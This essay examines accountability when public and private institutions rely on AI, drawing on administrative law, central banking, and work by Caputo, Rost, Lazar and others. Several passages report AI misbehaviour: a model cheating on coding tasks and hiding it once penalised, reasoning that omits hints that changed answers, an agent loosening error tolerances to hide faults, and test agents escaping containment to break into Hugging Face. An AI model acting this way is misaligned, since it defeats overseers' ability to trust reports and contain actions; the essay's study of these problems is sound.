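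Sometimes the agency doesn't have the information either. *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, attributes this to federal purchasing rules. Agencies buy most AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which treats the government as an ordinary customer for commercial goods, so an agency generally can't make Google reveal what it trained Gemini on. The White House budget office has told agencies to ask for more information, but its memos do not bind the companies. In March 2026, the government's purchasing agency proposed contract terms that would bind them, and the industry objected strongly.

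Goodwin and Salem want agencies to buy AI for rulemaking under Part 15 instead, which is slower but lets them negotiate terms on training and audits. Without information about a model's training and audits, they argue, an agency cannot know whether the model relied on something the law forbids the agency to consider, such as a stereotype from an internet forum.

An agency should know more about a tool this important, but a court would learn little about a particular rule from a list of the billions of pages a model was trained on. It would learn much more from the instructions, the drafts and the changes staff made, which the agency already has, whatever the contract says about training data. The purchasing rules matter more for keeping models available. Companies replace their models often, so a judge who wants to rerun an agency's instructions two years later may find that the model no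 longer exists, unless the contract required the company to keep it.

### Central banks

Central banks use AI mostly to prepare decisions. Central Banking's podcast *AI accountability in central banks* lists data analysis, risk management and anomaly detection as uses. Three legal experts from the International Monetary Fund, Marianne Bechara, Alessandro Gullo and Federica Giordano, say in the podcast that AI should never substitute for accountability, and that uses with greater risk and impact need more explanation.

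Many central bank laws protect officials from being sued personally for acts done in good faith. The IMF's lawyers warn that relying on AI without meaningful oversight may weaken this protection. An official who never looked at the analysis would find it hard to claim an honest mistake of judgement.

A rate-setting committee can easily meet the human-involvement requirement in form, because its members cast the votes themselves. If AI shapes the decision, it will probably do so earlier, through the forecasts and briefing papers that staff write for the meeting. No company can sue the committee for explaining an interest rate badly, so no judge will ask for the instructions staff gave a model. Warsh's 2014 recommendation that the Bank of England publish its main staff briefings alongside the transcripts would help only if the briefings record which parts a model produced, and readers would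 still have to wait eight years to see them.

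## Whether the precedents carry over to AI-heavy institutions

An AI-heavy institution is a public or private body in which AI systems do much of the analysis, drafting or deciding. A central bank whose staff use AI for forecasts and briefings may be turning into one. Its overseers already struggled to follow its economists. If the economists themselves can't fully explain work done with AI, publishing reasons may achieve less than it did when people did all the reasoning.

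### Why an AI system resembles an agency

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), Oxford researcher Nicholas Caputo points out that an advanced AI system could pose the same principal-agent problem that governments have faced with expert agencies, because it may know more than its overseers and pursue aims that differ from theirs. Yet Congress and the courts keep some control over agencies without mastering technical fields such as toxicology.

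In his account, control starts with a limited mandate. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" and be especially explicit when delegating a question of major importance. A court can then check whether the agency took comments and gave reasons, even if the judges can't tell whether the decision was right.

Caputo applies this kind of delegation to the use of AI in governing AI. For example, an AI company has to decide when a new model needs a full set of safety tests. People could give an AI system clear guidance and let it research and propose the threshold. An accountable person would then accept or reject the proposal. Caputo suggests that some choices, such as the military use of autonomous AI, may need to stay with people or under their close direction.

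He hopes AI systems will be easier to oversee than agencies. Researchers can read a model's written reasoning and examine its internal workings, which they can't do with an official.

The analogy is good, but Caputo overstates the legal side when he writes that agencies must give their true reasons. In practice, the *Chenery* rule requires agencies to give their reasons when they make a decision, and courts have rarely caught a false one. *State Farm* also depended on contradictions in NHTSA's own documents. A capable model can write thousands of consistent pages, so a judge would learn much less from finding no contradictions. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and says that administrative law fits AI badly in many areas.

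### When overseers can no longer judge

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that the analogy fails once the gap in ability becomes large enough. Theories of delegation tacitly assume what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. A legislature can delegate because it can monitor the agent, assess its work and take the power back. If the agent understands the legislature far better than the legislature understands the agent, the right to take the power back may be worth little.

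Rost uses central banks as an example of a real but bounded capability gap between overseers and the institution they oversee. Legislators, with help from staff economists, can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually choose a new one. These checks work more or less separately, so a central bank that publishes little may still face tough questions at a hearing. With a vastly more capable AI system, Rost expects the checks to fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge. The overseers could not interpret what the system disclosed or evaluate its answers, so they would not know when to impose a penalty.

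Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. The reasoning of COMPAS, a program that some US judges consult about a defendant's risk of reoffending, is hidden because its owner claims trade secrecy. Disclosure would fix that, but it would not help people follow reasoning that exceeds human ability. Rost accepts that his conclusion would change substantially if AI reasoning turned out to be merely hidden.

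Rost takes seriously the obvious solution of judging the system by its results, but sees two difficulties with it. The system's decisions may change the world so much that nobody can say what would have happened otherwise, and a very capable system could anticipate and influence the statistics people use to judge it.

Rost describes a hypothetical superintelligence with public authority, which is far from anything an agency can buy today. He also makes central banks sound more accountable than they are. The Senate confirmed Powell while inflation was above 8 percent, and the European Parliament can't remove anyone at the ECB. Legislators seldom judged monetary policy themselves and relied on other readers, so the most important gap is between the AI system and the best independent critic, who may have AI tools too.

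That makes the problem less immediate, but it could still develop gradually. Rost describes a legislature that sees an AI system perform well in one area and sensibly hands it another. Each step has democratic approval, but after enough steps no human institution can do the work any more.

### What a government owes an explanation for

Caputo and Rost mostly discuss whether oversight would work. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people who govern with computers owe it to everyone else to use their power for good ends, in the right way, and with the authority to use it. A system that always paid the correct benefits would satisfy only the first requirement. Lazar adds that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether the other two are met.

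Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer secretly pick 100 residents to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. She can't show that she has any authority, and he concludes that the town has failed to give her any.

In his view, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, not only to the person affected. An institution therefore doesn't have to explain every decision, as long as it could do so on demand, and it can often explain the system that makes the decisions instead. It has to show what rules the system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats similar people alike, whether a tiny change in the data would reverse the result, and which people made the choices behind it. It doesn't have to explain the mathematics inside a model.

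Australia's "Robodebt" scandal shows how much such an explanation can reveal. An automated system sent debt notices to people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Lazar reports that a lawsuit exposed the system's rule, which was to average a person's income over time. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging over the year makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, a mistake that anyone who can do the sum can see.

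Lazar rejects the objection that it is unfair to ask more of machines because humans also invent reasons after the fact. He argues that an institution can explain its procedure, evidence and authority without anyone reading an official's mind. Others say they would rather have a medical treatment that works than one a doctor can explain. He answers that trials can test a treatment, and that patients and doctors usually want the same thing. Governments often have neither advantage. If a judge detains someone because a program predicts that they will commit another crime, nobody will ever find out whether the prediction was right.

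Lazar is less clear about how much a "reasonably competent" citizen can leave to specialists. Few Americans could name the Federal Reserve's inflation target, so most people will have to leave nearly everything to specialists.

### Readers who rely on the same models

The outside specialists who check an AI-heavy agency will probably use AI too, because they won't have time to read everything themselves. But a critic whose model resembles the agency's may overlook the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were especially similar among the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

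Suppose an agency's model and a critic's model each miss one serious mistake in ten. If they fail independently, both will miss the same mistake one time in 100. If the critic's model misses 60 percent of the mistakes that the agency's model missed, both will miss six in 100.

The same thing can happen inside an agency. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) draws on research suggesting that public services stay stable partly because officials have different moral outlooks. They correct one another, question instructions and occasionally blow the whistle. Widespread use of similar AI systems could reduce this variety. The FDA's advisers had a dissent by one of the agency's own statisticians to work from. If an AI model had written the favourable assessment, a second copy of that model would have been less likely to dissent.

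An outside reader needs more than access to a good model. A different model would help somewhat, but people with their own data, such as a tenants' group that knows what its members pay in rent, would help more.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text doesn't always include what changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and that of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so 39 percent of the time. Later that year METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used hints too complicated to exploit without working through them, and found that the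 models' reasoning nearly always mentioned them. Newer models may behave differently. The results suggest that written reasoning records long calculations fairly well but is a poor record of simple influences. The influences an overseer would worry about, such as a leading instruction or a bias towards the cheaper option, tend to be simple.

An AI system offers one kind of evidence that officials can't. If an agency has kept the same version of its model, it can rerun a decision with a single fact changed to see whether the decision depended on that fact, whereas nobody can rerun an FOMC meeting with unemployment a point higher. For simple influences, this test is probably more reliable than asking the model to explain its decision.

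### Outcomes, forums and numbers of decisions

Laypeople can check some results of an AI-heavy agency, such as how many people it refused, how long applicants waited and how many won on appeal, but they can't easily see how many eligible people never applied. Training a system to meet targets adds a further risk. An agency that trains a system to reduce successful appeals might get better decisions, or it might get refusal letters that discourage people from appealing. It would be safer for another body to collect the figures, and for the agency to keep some of them out of training.

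Public agencies still answer to legislatures, courts and presidents, whatever software they use. But a legislature that orders an agency to stop using an AI system needs someone else to do the work. Schmitz and Bryson also warn that a supplier could blackmail a government that depends on it alone. Private AI companies mostly don't answer to any comparable body.

The number of decisions is the hardest problem. Even at Anthropic, people can't read everything that AI systems produce, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring software analysed over a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those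 reach a person, so the human reviewers depend on software to pick the right ones.

Random sampling avoids that dependence, but it can miss rare errors. If inspectors read 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no serious error, they can be about 95 percent confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1 percent. An agency that makes a million decisions a year could still be making nearly 10,000 serious errors.

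### A model has no career to lose

Newcomers to the FOMC seem to have prepared more once they expected outsiders to read their words. In Holmström's account of career concerns, the incentive to prepare depends on how much weight an official puts on the future. An AI system with no stake in its later reputation has no such incentive, so publishing its reasoning does not make the system more careful, though readers may still learn something from the reasoning.

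DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, makes a similar argument about AI agents that run scientific computing jobs. An agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation could loosen the error tolerance until the run finishes, hiding the fault the scientists needed to see. A person who did this would know that it might damage their career. Engineers can retrain the agent or shut it down afterwards, but that puts no pressure on it when it makes the choice. Schmitz and Bryson similarly argue that disciplining civil servants depends on their caring about rank, pay and freedom.

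Developers might one day build systems that care about their own future. DeBardeleben doubts that this would be safer, because such a system would have a reason to resist shutdown or conceal its faults. For now, the pressure has to fall on the people who operate AI systems and those who train them.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody directed each step, but DeBardeleben points out that people at OpenAI had chosen the goal, made the models less likely to refuse and trusted a containment system that failed. Legal liability gives a company reason to make such choices more carefully. He thinks liability works best when it leads to controls that operate before the AI acts, such as narrower permissions and a separate check on risky steps. Whatever proposes an action should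 not be the only thing that approves and audits it.

In the FOMC research, publication seemed to matter more to the regional bank presidents, who answer to their own boards. This suggests that making one named official responsible for each AI system would work better than spreading responsibility across an agency and its suppliers. But the threat to an official's career works only on things she can control. Someone who has to sign 10,000 outputs a day can't read them all, and punishing her for a mistake in one of them would be arbitrary. Schmitz and Bryson therefore want lines of accountability to be fair as well as clear, and want staff to be able to verify that their AI tools work.

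Training shapes a model roughly as a career shapes an official, since developers reward some behaviour and discourage the rest. But they can reward only what they observe. In 2025 OpenAI researchers studied a model that cheated on coding tasks and openly wrote about its plans in its reasoning. When they penalised it strongly for writing about these plans, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The conformity effect at the FOMC was mild by comparison. A government that wants to use a model's reasoning as evidence should be wary of training that rewards the model for making its reasoning look acceptable.

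### Explaining policies instead of outputs

The Federal Reserve explains about eight interest rate decisions a year, but not why a particular family's mortgage became more expensive. An AI-heavy agency could similarly give reasons for the policies that govern its systems while leaving most outputs unexplained.

An agency that handles two million claims a year might need to defend only a few dozen such policies. They would cover the system's goal, the data it may use, the cases that must go to a person, and the mistakes the agency is prepared to accept. Legislators can sensibly debate whether refusing one eligible person is worse than paying five ineligible ones without knowing how the model estimates eligibility. This is close to Tucker's division of labour between the public and the experts.

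A central bank's policy and its action are almost the same thing, because the bank sets the rate it announces. The gap between policy and action is larger with AI. Lazar welcomes Anthropic's decision to publish a "constitution" of principles for Claude, but he complains that nobody can see how Claude applies them. An agency that uses AI would therefore have to test a sample of outputs against its policy and publish the results. It should do this again after each software update, since an update can change how the system treats people even when nobody has decided to change the policy.

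Under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, someone who loses her benefits is entitled to the reasons for the decision in her own case. Good reasons for the policy are not much help to her. AI makes case-specific reasons easy to write, and she is unusually well placed to check them because she knows what she earned. A short letter stating the rule and the facts used would help her more than a long, fluent justification.

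### An agency that lets AI propose benefit thresholds

A hypothetical agency pays a housing supplement of $200 a month to households with incomes below $1,800 a month. The legislature has told it to prevent serious hardship within a fixed budget. Each year an AI system proposes the income threshold and a board of five officials adopts it.

This year the system proposes $1,650. The change would remove 40,000 households and save $96 million a year. The system's written explanation is that rents have fallen. But the real cause is that a contractor told the system last year to reduce payment errors. Most errors involve people with irregular earnings, many of whom have incomes between $1,650 and $1,800.

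The minutes of the board's meeting would show five officials agreeing that rents have fallen. They could be accurate and still omit the decision that mattered. The agency could keep a better record than the FOMC does by logging all of the system's instructions, data and drafts. The log would reveal the contractor's instruction, provided the agency had to disclose the log to someone who would read it.

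Advance guidance might catch the problem sooner. Suppose the agency had announced in January that the threshold would move in line with rents. Rents fell by 1 percent, which implies a threshold of $1,782. A journalist could find the $132 difference and ask about it. The agency could also publish what the system would propose in a range of imaginary situations, such as a recession or a 5 percent rise in rents. No central bank can state its reaction function that precisely. But the agency would have to run the tests again after each update, because the published answers would no longer hold.

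During a comment period, a tenants' group could point out that rents had barely fallen and that people with irregular earnings would lose most, and the agency would have to reply. But in the US the agency might not have to hold a comment period, because the APA's exemptions also cover rules on benefits.

An impact statement would have to compare options, and AI makes this much easier, because the system can estimate the effects of 50 thresholds with almost as little effort as two. The net benefit figure would be less informative, because taxpayers gain the $96 million that poor households lose, so it is zero apart from running costs. Under the income weights in the 2023 White House guidance, since withdrawn, a dollar lost by a household on 40 percent of the median income counts as about $3.60, which raises the loss to about $346 million. Choosing between these figures is a political judgement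 that the board should make openly. The statement would be of little use if the system that proposed the cut also wrote the analysis, since it might leave out the payment errors again.

A court could strike down the new threshold because a 1 percent fall in rents does not explain an 8 percent cut. If the system had cited budget pressure instead, the judges might well have upheld the same threshold without hearing about the contractor. At a claimant's hearing, an official could check whether her income exceeded $1,650 but could not consider whether $1,650 was a sensible threshold.

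Even after a successful challenge, someone has to set a new threshold. If the agency no longer employs analysts, the board will have to use the same system again. Rost's worry about losing the ability to take power back therefore applies well before superintelligence. A legislature that wants to keep that ability may have to pay for people who can do the job, even when the system does it better.

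### Anthropic's measure of its own research

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working without any human involvement. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

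Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, which meant doing large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic produced these numbers. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

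A separate copy of Claude is not an independent reader, because it may share the first copy's blind spots, including any tendency to overrate or underrate Claude's work. The result depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between collaborating and leading. At least 64 percent of the work is at the "collaborates" level. If another rater moved a tenth of that up a level, the index would rise from 26 to about 32 percent. Anthropic could benefit from either a high or a low figure. A high one advertises Claude and supports the company's warnings about fast progress, while a low one might reassure regulators.

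The ratings would be easy to test by having a competitor's model, or people who had not seen Claude's answers, rate a random sample of the tasks. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the method with their own data and have a third party validate it.

By Bovens's definition, Anthropic was transparent but not accountable when it published the index, because no law obliged it to publish and no forum can make it defend the index. A few days before publication, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for government regulation. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

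### What outside evaluators add

In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access to its systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions. This arrangement is quite close to O'Neill's idea of intelligent accountability.

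NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object publicly to those redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, currently needs approval to publish.

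METR is a competent reviewer, and its conclusions do not rest on Claude's ratings alone. Its independence is harder to assess. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but it still chooses which evaluators get access. Reuters also reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations.

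UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. A bank inspector works for an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. The security consultant Jacob Krell also objects to the team's size, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

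METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic on November 5. According to the website Globaia's summary, it estimated that progress there had about doubled in speed. METR also acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. This fairly describes what an embedded evaluator can offer, since readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR instead of the company.

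The assessment also shows the limits of that trust. In September, Anthropic said that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week went to safety. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company called this figure conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. METR was going to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capability, but according to Globaia, Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusions.
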